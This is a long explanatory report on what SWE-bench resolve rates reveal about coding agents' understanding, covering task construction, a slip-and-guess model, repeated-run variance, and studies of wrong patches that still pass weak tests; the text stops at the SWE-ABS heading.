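# Resolve rates and task knowledge: what a passed software-engineering benchmark shows about what a coding agent understood

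## How a repository issue becomes a score, and what counts as task knowledge

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that repair and extend software. Each task pairs a snapshot of a real program's code with a written bug report or feature request. The system has to change the code accordingly, and the change is then checked with tests the system never sees. The system's score, called the resolve rate, is the share of tasks it passes. Readers often take this score as a measure of both how many faults a system can fix and how well it understands the code. Test results are direct evidence of a system's ability to fix faults, but how much they show about its understanding depends on how the tasks are made and exactly what the tests check.

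Most systems that researchers now test this way are agents. An agent is a language model together with a program, called the scaffold, that lets the model read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until it submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

### From a merged pull request to a task

Open-source projects keep their code and its full history of changes in a repository, usually on GitHub. Users report bugs there in posts called issues. A developer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. The project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. A merged pull request therefore provides most of what a benchmark task needs: a problem, a starting point, a reference solution and a way to check answers.

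Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests for each candidate twice, first with only the new tests added to the old code and then with the developers' fix added too. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed in the first run and passed in the second. They also dropped tasks whose tests call functions or classes that the fix introduced, since nobody could guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks.

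A script splits each pull request by file path. Changes to test files become the test patch, and everything else becomes the gold patch, the fix that the developers merged. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix, but not the gold patch, the tests, or the discussion in which the developers decided what the fix should do. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the median gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually within a single function.

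In the 2023 experiments, a search program chose files by matching words in the issue, and the model wrote its patch in one pass from what it was given, with no way to explore the repository. Agents now search the repository themselves and can run the code, so they can learn things during the attempt that were in neither the prompt nor their training.

### How the tests give a verdict

Two groups of tests determine each patch's score. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the faulty code and pass with the developers' fix (the gold patch), so they check whether the fault is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that fix, so they check whether anything else broke. Both groups come only from the test files that the original pull request touched. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

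To grade a patch, the evaluation program restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the program tries once to repair its formatting. Write F for a task's fail-to-pass tests and P for its pass-to-pass tests. The rule is then:

A patch resolves the task if and only if it applies to the code and every test in F and every test in P passes afterwards.

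A test that is missing from the output counts as failed. The resolve rate is the share of all tasks that are resolved, with no partial credit. Jimenez and colleagues distinguish five kinds of failure, all scored zero, ranging from a patch that fixes the fault but breaks something else to one that changes nothing the tests can detect.

One task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, illustrates the rule. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a good task. SymPy's `kernS` function turns a string into a mathematical expression. A user reported that it crashes on the string `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and included the line where it stops, `hit = kern in s`, and the error that the variable `kern` was "referenced before assignment". Python gives this error when a function reads a variable that has not yet been set, so some path through `kernS` must skip the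 line that sets `kern`. The agent has to find and fix that path.

The hidden test patch adds one assertion to the existing test of `kernS`, requiring the result for `(2*x)/(x-1)` to equal the expression 2*x/(x-1). On the old code, the call crashes and the test fails. The task is resolved if the agent's patch makes the call return the right expression and the pass-to-pass tests still pass. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, each resolved task adds 0.2 percentage points to the score.

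### SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

In the first experiments on the original SWE-bench, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks when the search program chose its files. By August 2024 the best agents had reached 20%. The official SWE-bench site now also lists a subset of 300 tasks that is cheaper to run, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and a set of 480 tasks whose issues include images.

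SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the benchmark's original designers. For OpenAI, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for vague issue texts and for tests that reject valid solutions. Three people labelled each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. The developers looked mainly for tasks that were unfair to the agent. They could report the opposite defect, tests that a wrong patch can pass, only in a free-text field. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of Verified when the subset was released, against 16% of the original set. R&D World (2026) listed 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Polinder's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 96.0% a month later. Scores are now close to the maximum, and the benchmark is going out of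 use. OpenAI withdrew support for it in February 2026 in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 still included it in July, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 in September listed only related benchmarks.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 public tasks, 858 held back to check for overfitting, and 276 from the private code of startups. The changes are larger, with gold patches averaging 107 lines across four files. The agent also gets more help, because people wrote a list of requirements for each task, based on what the tests check, and where necessary named the functions and classes that the tests expect. Without these additions, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to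 tests that reject valid alternatives. With the additions, the prompt also supplies part of what an agent must know about the required behaviour. The top score on the public tasks was 43.6% in 2025. By June 2026, according to R&D World, Mythos 5 had scored 80.3%, Claude Fable 5 80.0% and GPT-5.5 58.6%, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) has since estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

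Each of these figures is for a model in a particular scaffold. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran the same models on the public Pro tasks in two scaffolds. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 38.3% of them with a bare command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that scores on Verified also improved significantly after a February 2026 upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits.

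### What skills Verified tests

In Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed the benchmark's 500 tasks and found mostly small repairs. Annotators had estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Fixes in the under-15-minute group change five lines on average. Bug fixes make up 87% of the set, and nearly half of all tasks come from the web framework Django.

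Several of these features reduce how much an agent has to find out for itself. The repositories are famous and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so a model's training data probably included the code and perhaps the issue. Some issue texts also propose a fix, which other researchers have called a leak of the solution. Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often contain such suggestions and many projects ask for them. Their argument seems right as a defence of the benchmark's realism, but it does not justify inferring understanding from a pass, because an agent needs to understand little to copy a good suggestion.

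Brand and Denain also estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, with unclear issues or tests that are too strict. This is a rough estimate, extrapolated from 40 tasks that none of the top five agents at the time could solve. Five percent of the 500 tasks is 25, and a score of 96.0% leaves only about 20 unresolved. If the estimate is roughly right, the best models now pass some tasks in which the issue does not determine what the tests require. They may have written a more thorough fix than the issue called for, guessed well, or had information from another source.

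Their conclusion about the benchmark is modest and concerns what agents can get done. They wrote that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own.

### Who reads the score as understanding

Stronger interpretations of resolve rates began with the benchmark's designers. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that resolving the issues frequently requires understanding and coordinating changes across several functions, classes and files. In an appendix they went further, stating that the task "requires understanding" and that a model could not do it feasibly or consistently from memory. Their evidence was that resolve rates showed no consistent relation to the year of the issue, whereas a model that relied on memory should presumably do better on older ones. This evidence was weak because the models in that comparison resolved fewer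 than one task in twenty. Even a firm result would have ruled out only memory, and there are other ways to pass without understanding. Jimenez and colleagues also cautioned, in a point later readers tend to omit, that tests alone cannot guarantee that a model's code is reliable, because such code is often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than a human's.

Teaching material has adopted the stronger reading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes "coding ability", which is writing correct functions, from "software engineering ability", which includes understanding systems and navigating codebases. It presents SWE-bench as the benchmark that exposes the gap between them.

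Deng and colleagues infer a lack of understanding from failure. They had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed rollout and choose one cause of failure. For the failed patches that Claude Opus 4.1 submitted, GPT-5 most often chose "wrong solution", and they took this as a sign that the model had trouble understanding the problem. That may often be true, but they also acknowledge that a correct solution can fail the original tests. GPT-5, which was given only failed rollouts, may well have labelled some correct solutions "wrong solution".

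OpenAI used Verified in its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for tracking dangerous capabilities, as one measure of how much a model can do without supervision. Whether the model understood what it fixed may not matter much for that purpose, but it matters to a maintainer deciding whether to merge a patch that the tests only partly cover, and to anyone predicting how the agent will do on unpublished code.

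### Task knowledge

This report uses the term task knowledge for what an agent needs to know to fix an issue for the right reason, because "understanding" is too loose a word to test for. Task knowledge has four parts: where the fault is, why it occurs, what the code should do instead, and what would show that the fix works. In the SymPy case, the fault is in the function `kernS`, at the line that reads `kern`. It occurs because one path through the function never sets that variable. The function should return the right expression for every input that takes this path, including the user's string. Good evidence for the fix would be that calls with the user's string and others like it crash before the change and succeed after it.

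An agent can have some of these parts without the others. Jimenez and colleagues describe an attempt at an issue in Sphinx, a documentation generator, where one section of the output was wrong when a certain setting was on. The model edited the correct function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, instead of checking the setting first. A test with the setting off exposed the mistake. The model had the location (the prompt had included the right file) but lacked the required behaviour. This was probably common at the time, because Claude 2's resolve rate rose only to 4.8% when the designers gave it exactly the files that the gold patch edits.

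Task knowledge also differs by origin. Prior knowledge is what the model had before the rollout began, for instance because its training data included SymPy's source code or the later version with the bug fixed. Acquired knowledge is what the agent gains during the rollout by reading and running code. Either can lead to an identical patch, so the patch alone does not show which one produced it.

But prior knowledge and knowledge gained during the rollout behave differently when conditions change. A model has the same prior knowledge in every scaffold, so the 12-point difference between GPT-5.4 mini's two results on Pro must come from the rollout, either from what the agent found out or from how well it turned what it knew into edits. Private code removes most or all of the prior knowledge. GPT-5 resolved 15.7% of Pro's tasks from startups' private code, against 25.9% or 41.8% of the public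 tasks, depending on the spending limit. Some of that gap may reflect missing prior knowledge, but the startups' code may also be harder to work with, and the resolve rates cannot separate the two explanations.

A correct patch is different from either kind of knowledge. A patch is correct if it makes the code behave as it should, however the agent arrived at it, and an agent can produce one by copying the user's suggestion or by trying edits until the error goes away. An agent that knows everything relevant can also fail to produce one. When Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5 on Pro under a tight budget, 73% of its failed rollouts ended without a submitted patch, mostly because of trouble with the tools. Those failures are poor evidence about what the model had worked out. A patch can also pass the tests without being correct, because the tests try only some of the inputs that matter.

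An agent may have or lack task knowledge, and its patch may pass or fail, which gives four cases. The table simplifies by treating knowledge as all or nothing, though an agent may have some of its four parts without the others. The two SymPy patches are invented, and the other two examples are real tasks.

| | Patch passes the tests | Patch fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has the task knowledge** | It finds the route on which `kernS` never sets `kern` and repairs it for every input. | It sees that scikit-learn ignores a `copy` setting and deals with it sensibly, but the test demands an exact warning message that the issue never mentions. |
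| **Agent lacks the task knowledge** | It makes `kernS` return the expected expression for the one string in the issue, and similar strings still crash. | It edits the right function in Sphinx but ignores the setting that should control it. |

The scikit-learn case comes from OpenAI's screening of the original benchmark. The developers had agreed on the warning's wording in the pull request, which the agent cannot see, so OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve. A resolve rate is the total of the left-hand column and does not show how that total divides between the two rows.

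## What a pass rate can and cannot say about knowledge

Exams produce the same four cases. A pupil sometimes understands fractions but miscopies a digit, or picks the right answer without understanding them. Education researchers have a simple model for inferring knowledge from marks. Applying it to coding agents shows which other quantities we need before we can infer anything about knowledge from a resolve rate.

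### Slips and guesses

The model comes from Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method tutoring software uses to estimate whether a pupil has mastered a skill. Corbett and Anderson introduced it in 1994, according to the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022). The method treats each skill as either learned or unlearned and has two error rates. *Learning meets Assessment* (Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues, 2018) defines the slip rate as the probability that a pupil who has mastered the skill answers wrongly, and the guess rate as the probability that a pupil who has not mastered it answers correctly.

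For a coding agent, let k be the share of tasks on which the agent has the task knowledge when it submits its patch. Let s be its chance of passing with that knowledge (one minus the slip rate) and g its chance of passing without it. The resolve rate R is then

R = k·s + (1 − k)·g

The terms "slip" and "guess" cover more here than they do in a classroom. A slip is any failure by a model that has the required knowledge, including when a test wrongly rejects its patch. A guess is any pass by a model that lacks that knowledge, including when it recalls the right fix from memory.

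If s is greater than g, the equation rearranges to k = (R − g)/(s − g). A benchmark run supplies only R, which is not enough to determine the three unknowns. The same R is compatible with any k from 0, where the agent knows nothing and g equals R, to 1, where it knows everything and s equals R. Reading the resolve rate as the share of tasks understood assumes that both errors are zero or that they cancel.

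For an agent with a resolve rate R of 0.70, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the agent had the knowledge as k·s/R after a pass and k·(1 − s)/(1 − R) after a failure. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) describes how tutoring software makes the same calculation after each answer. The values of s and g below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Illustrative assumption | s | g | k | Chance of knowledge after a pass | Chance of knowledge after a failure |
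|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge nearly decides the outcome | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Agents often fail despite knowledge | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Agents often pass without knowledge | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

On a 500-task benchmark, each row gives the same 350 passes and 150 failures. But when s is 0.75, the agent had the knowledge on 111 of the tasks it failed, and when g is 0.50, it lacked the knowledge on 139 of the tasks it passed. The high slip rate hardly affects what one can infer from a pass, but it makes failures nearly useless as evidence of ignorance. This weakens inferences like the one Deng and colleagues drew from Claude Opus 4.1's failed patches.

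The difference s − g also determines how much the resolve rate rises when an agent understands more of the tasks. With s at 0.95, understanding another 10% of the tasks raises the rate by 8.5 points if g is 0.10, but by only 4.5 points if g is 0.50.

A very high resolve rate, R, puts a floor under k, the share of tasks for which the agent had the knowledge. Since s, the pass rate with the knowledge, cannot exceed 1, k must be at least (R − g)/(1 − g), where g is the pass rate without it. The best models now reach a resolve rate of 0.96 on Verified, which makes the minimum 0.92 if g is 0.50 and 0.60 if g is 0.90. Anyone who doubts that these models have the knowledge therefore has to argue that they could pass most of the tasks without it. Research on weak tests and memorised fixes bears on the size of g, while research on over-strict tests and on agents that find the right code but still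 fail bears on s.

Tutoring software compensates for the missing information by asking many questions about the same skill. Deonovic and colleagues note that, even then, the parameters of knowledge tracing are not identifiable without constraints, meaning that different sets of values fit the same answers equally well. For a related family of diagnostic tests, *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) works out which designs allow researchers to recover the slip and guess rates. SWE-bench is poorly designed for this purpose because each fault appears in only one task, so no second question checks whether the agent knows why `kernS` crashes.

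### What a yes-or-no state leaves out

An agent can have or lack each of the four parts of task knowledge, which gives 16 possible states, each with its own chance of passing. A full statistical model would have 31 unknowns, made up of the 16 pass probabilities and the shares of cases in each state, of which only 15 are independent because they sum to 1. The model that edited the right function in Sphinx but ignored the setting had some of the four parts and lacked others, and it is hard to say whether a pass in that state should count as a guess.

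The chances also differ from task to task. On the scikit-learn task whose test requires a warning message that the issue does not mention, s is close to zero for an agent that relies only on the issue and the code. The formula still holds if s is an average over the tasks where the agent has the knowledge and g is an average over the tasks where it lacks it, but these sets of tasks differ between agents. A strong agent lacks the knowledge mainly on hard tasks, where a lucky pass may be rarer, so a guess rate estimated for a weak agent does not transfer to a strong one.

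Also, k does not separate prior knowledge from knowledge that the agent acquired during the rollout. Knowledge tracing can estimate a parameter for learning between questions because it follows a pupil through a series of answers, whereas a resolve rate records only how each rollout ended.

### What repeated rollouts add

An obvious substitute for more questions is more attempts at the same one. Agents rarely do the same thing twice, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds, at two settings of this randomness, ten times each on all 500 Verified tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in resolve rate. Turning off the deliberate randomness did not remove the variation, which also arises from how the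 hardware does its arithmetic. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs, and a gain of one point about 36.

Two measures summarise repeated attempts. Pass-at-n is the share of tasks that at least one of n attempts solves, and pass-hat-n is the share that all n attempts solve. (The literature writes them pass@k and pass^k, but k already stands for knowledge here.) If an agent passed a task in c of m recorded runs, the estimates for that task are

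pass-at-n = 1 − C(m − c, n)/C(m, n)  and  pass-hat-n = C(c, n)/C(m, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. With three passes in ten runs, for example, the chance that five randomly chosen runs include at least one pass is 1 − 21/252, or 92%, and the chance that all five pass is zero.

DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, resolved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. It resolved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

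The gap persists in newer models on harder work. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, built 69 tasks that each chain 5 to 15 large requests, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter from version 5.1 to 5.5. The agent always continues from its own earlier code, and a rollout solves a task only if every step passes. They ran four rollouts per task for each of nine models.

| Model | Solve rate | Pass-at-4 |
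|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon solved 19 tasks at least once, averaging about 1.5 successes in four attempts on each (28 successes in total). Fable 5.1 solved 17 tasks at least once, averaging about 2.9 successes on each (49 in total). Fable therefore solved fewer tasks but was much more reliable on those it could solve.

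On some tasks, the gap between pass-at-4 and the solve rate may come from slips by a model that has the knowledge it needs, but it can also come from variation in what the model knows or from luck. An agent that passes once in four attempts may have found the cause of the problem only in that attempt, so that its knowledge varied rather than its execution. Or it may never have had the knowledge and passed by luck. Pass-at-n rises with n even for an agent that knows nothing, provided g is above zero, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Slips also have a larger effect in the chained tasks. An agent that knew everything needed for all eight steps of a typical task, and had an independent 0.95 chance of passing each one, would complete the chain only 66% of the time.

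An agent's result on a single issue is often the same across repeated runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 Verified tasks. It passed 68% of the runs. If every task had had a 68% chance of passing on each run, about seven tasks would have passed all eight times. Instead, 77 did, and 28 never passed. This rules out one kind of guessing, in which the agent passed each of those 77 tasks by getting lucky eight times in a row.

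An agent that passes a task every time may still be relying on a shortcut. Suppose an agent always passes half of a benchmark's tasks and never passes the other half. It may understand every task it passes. Or it may understand only half of those and pass the rest because it always writes an incomplete patch that the tests accept, or always recalls the published fix. Its pass-at-n and pass-hat-n are 0.5 in both cases, for every n.

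Three attempts per task would be enough to recover k, s and g if attempts were independent given the agent's state of knowledge, and if s and g were the same on every task. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested this kind of independence on language models that judged whether an answer matched a reference. Seven models judged 250 answers ten times each under three sets of instructions. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudged an answer once usually misjudged it again. A statistical model that assumed independence gave 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers that missed the true rate in all 42 settings.

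They did much better after adding a parameter for the correlation, but this takes at least five ratings per item. If the repeats agree perfectly, no number of ratings helps, because the data then depend on a single combination of the unknowns, which has the same form as the formula for R. Judging answers differs from repairing code, but the coding results of Shen and colleagues cluster similarly. Even a well-fitted model would only sort tasks into those an agent tends to pass and those it tends to fail, and calling the first group "known" would still be an assumption.

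### Ability and difficulty

Results from many agents on the same tasks allow a finer analysis. Item response theory, which exam designers use to place test-takers and questions on a common scale, gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, applied it to four coding benchmarks and split an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold:

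P(pass) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. An agent passes a task half the time when its total ability equals the task's difficulty, and 88% of the time when its total ability is two units higher.

Ordinary item response theory can assign a difficulty to a task only after agents have attempted it. Ge and colleagues instead trained a model to predict difficulty from the issue text, the repository, the tests and the gold patch. They scored predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Verified tasks held out of the training data, their best predictor scored 0.841, compared with 0.718 for one that used only each agent's average. For new pairings of a known model with a known scaffold, the score was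 0.930. Predictions were weaker for an entirely new benchmark. They scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 0.913 for a model fitted to the real results.

This is useful for choosing tasks and saving money on evaluations, but it predicts only whether an agent will pass. A task is rated as difficult if its fault is obscure, but also if its tests require something the issue never mentions. An agent is rated as able if it diagnoses faults well, but also if it remembers many fixes. In one comparison, predictions for Verified improved from 0.786 to 0.845 when the predictor had the repository, tests and gold patch as well as the issue. This fits the view that difficulty depends partly on how the benchmark grades, although Ge and colleagues caution that their experiments do not establish causes.

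A richer version of the theory comes closer to slips and guesses by giving each task a floor, the chance that a very weak agent passes, and a ceiling, the chance that a very strong one does. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, fitted it to four versions of SWE-bench. The floor and ceiling look like g and s for a single task, but the theory defines weak and strong by how often agents pass, not by what they know. If mainly the high-scoring models have memorised a fix, their passes on that task count as ability and do not raise the floor. Duan and colleagues also argue that a pass or fail leaves out how the agent reached that result. They added summaries of past trajectories to the fit, but their aim was to estimate full scores from a tenth of the tasks, not to measure knowledge.

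Splitting ability between model and scaffold does not isolate prior knowledge either. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public runs on Verified. Among the 35 runs whose models and scaffolds overlapped enough to compare, models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 14% and particular pairings for 5%. With only ten models and ten scaffolds, the models' share could plausibly lie anywhere from 54% to 93%. That share also includes more than facts learned in training, because a better model may search the repository more sensibly, draw more from what it reads and make fewer mistakes in the patch.

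### What small differences in score show

Small gaps in resolve rate are a poor guide even to which of two agents is better. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited the published results of 254 submissions to four versions of SWE-bench, 134 of them to Verified. The top ten submissions on Verified all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 of the 500 tasks distinguish them. Among the 16 leading submissions, the higher scorer in a typical pair had also solved 93.5% of the tasks that the lower scorer solved, compared with the 77.4% expected from their scores alone.

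When all ten agents solve a task, they may not all have understood it. The task may be easy, its tests may be weak, or the fix may be in every agent's training data. The audit offers some evidence for the first explanation, since annotators had rated 49% of the 285 tasks that all ten solved as work of under 15 minutes, against 14% of the 51 that all ten failed. Like Jimenez and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found no clear relation between a task's age and how often agents solved it, but they acknowledge that age is only a proxy for exposure to the fix. If the training data included both old and new fixes, agents could recall them and still solve old and new tasks at similar rates.

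They compared neighbours on the leaderboard with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. It checks whether those tasks are split between the two agents more unevenly than coin tosses would often produce. Neighbours in the top thirty typically disagreed on 61 tasks and their totals differed by one, a split of roughly 31 to 30. The test found no significant difference in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. On the full set of 2,294 tasks, where scores were much further apart, it found significant differences in 14 of 23 pairs. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that two agents are equal, and larger gaps within the top thirty were often significant before correction for the number of comparisons. Each submission was a single run, so the tests also leave out the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

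The highest score in the audit was 79.2%, well below the best that developers now report, but the problem is no smaller at those higher scores. Claude Opus 5's 96.0% and Claude Mythos 5's 95.5% differ by two or three tasks in 500. With a single run of each model, a difference that small could not be statistically significant, whichever tasks each model failed.

Ranking agents by knowledge is even harder, because two agents can differ in s and g as well as in k. The two leaders in the audit each solved 396 tasks, 378 of them in common. Suppose, for illustration, that both had an s of 0.95, but the first passed 10% of the tasks it did not understand and the second, with more fixes in memory, passed 50%. The first would then have understood 81% of the tasks and the second 65%. A third agent that understood 80% of the tasks, with the same s and the lower guess rate, would score 78.0% and rank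 below both, even though it understood more tasks than the second.

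## Patches that pass the tests but are wrong or incomplete

Hidden tests that accept wrong patches raise the guess rate g and so make a pass weaker evidence of task knowledge.

Researchers who study automatic bug fixing faced this problem long before language models. They call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, cite an early manual check that found only 11 of 84 plausible patches for Java bugs were correct.

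### Why the developers' tests accept wrong patches

A developer who writes a test for a pull request usually already has the fix and wants to confirm that it works. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the gold patch, but nobody has checked that they also fail on the other wrong versions an agent might write. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI traced the opposite fault, overly strict tests, to the same practice of writing tests to validate one particular change.

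*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in benchmark tests. The first is a coverage gap, where the tests never run some of the code that a patch affects. Wang and colleagues found an example in SymPy, where an agent's patch was meant to catch a `SympifyError` but used that name without defining it. Python looks up such a name only when an error occurs, and the tests never triggered one there.

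The second weakness is what Yu, Cao and colleagues call a semantic blind spot, where the tests run the code but do not detect that it behaves wrongly. Their main example comes from Django, which can open a command-line client for a PostgreSQL database. The issue was a request to start the client through Python's `subprocess.run` function, with the password in an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables must be strings, so the gold patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The original test uses only the password `'secret'`, which is already a string. Agents submitted 25 patches without the conversion, and all of them passed, although they fail if the password is set to a number. A coverage tool would not have revealed the problem, because the test does run the relevant line.

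Writing tests that distinguish many versions of the code is much harder than writing tests that distinguish two. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for tests written by language models, using 619 tasks and 82,579 patches from coding agents. A set of tests had to reproduce the issue, accept the correct patches and reject the incorrect ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, reports that the best setup reproduced the issue on 59% of tasks but met all three conditions on only 9%. The exact figure depends on how many patches each task has. The benchmarks' own tests determine which patches are labelled correct, so a wrong patch that passes them counts as correct.

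### PatchDiff: comparing behaviour with the gold patch

Wang and colleagues studied 877 passing patches that three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) produced on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each project's other test files, which the benchmark leaves out, and found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests the gold patch passes. One Django patch encoded session data in a form that the project's existing decoding function apparently could not read.

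To look beyond the project's own tests, they built PatchDiff, which searches for a situation in which the agent's patch and the gold patch behave differently. It has four steps:

1. Run the project's tests on both versions and record the chains of function calls that lead to the changed code.
2. Choose up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that reach the changed code in the fewest steps.
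3. Give a language model both patches, the surrounding code and examples of the calls, and ask it for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. If a test fails with both, the model gets two chances to repair it.
4. Run each test 20 times on each version. Keep it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of these had passed all of the project's own tests. The researchers could also try two general-purpose test generators on a subset of 133 patches. PatchDiff found differences for 56 of them, and the generators found none.

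A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue did not make clear which behaviour was right. One undecided patch was for a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib that occurred when users saved certain figures to a file. The agent's patch leaves the canvas, the object the figure is drawn on, out of the saved file, so it is missing when the user loads the figure again. With the gold patch, the canvas is available after loading. The issue describes only the crash, so it does not settle whether the canvas should be available.

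One of the wrong patches is for SymPy. A user had turned off automatic evaluation and could not create an ordinary point in SymPy because of an error about imaginary coordinates. SymPy checks each coordinate for an imaginary part, but with evaluation off, the result of that check counted as true for every coordinate. The gold patch tests whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The user's example then works and the hidden tests pass, but SymPy now also accepts points that have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed this with a test that tries to create such a point.

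Half of the 22 wrong patches broke behaviour that had worked before, as this one did. Six fixed only part of the issue, three made unrelated changes that caused problems, and two contained plain coding errors. Running all of the project's tests would have caught only half of the 22.

From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' resolve rates by 6.4 percentage points on average. The estimate assumes that the 77 patches are representative of the 260, and it counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Neither figure includes wrong patches whose errors PatchDiff did not trigger.

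### UTBoost: generating extra tests

PatchDiff gives its language model both patches and asks for a test that distinguishes them. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead asks for better tests of the issue in general. It gives GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository. The model picks the files, then the functions, then the lines where new tests belong, and writes several dozen candidates. UTBoost runs these on the gold patch and on every agent's passing patch. Whenever the results differ, two of the researchers review the case.

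One new test concerned Seaborn, a library for statistical charts. In the issue, a user asked for `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, to handle missing data. The original test has missing values in both x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then have different lengths. The patch passes the original test but fails when a value is missing from x alone, which is surely the kind of data the user had in mind.

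The researchers tested submissions from 45 agents on Verified and 44 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. They found 36 different tasks whose tests were too weak, 26 of them in Verified. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.8%) failed the new tests.

The study counts 345 wrong patches across the two benchmarks, which passed either because the tests were not thorough enough or because the evaluation program misread the test log. In one Django task, the log split a test's result over two lines, and the program recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Fixing only the log reader exposed 79 wrong patches on Verified. These had failed an existing test without anyone noticing, so they are not evidence of how thorough the tests were.

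The corrections lowered the best score on Verified only from 55.0% to 53.6%. This small drop may understate the problem, because UTBoost detects a weak test only if one of its own tests shows that an agent's patch is wrong.

### SWE-ABS: testing against deliberately wrong patches

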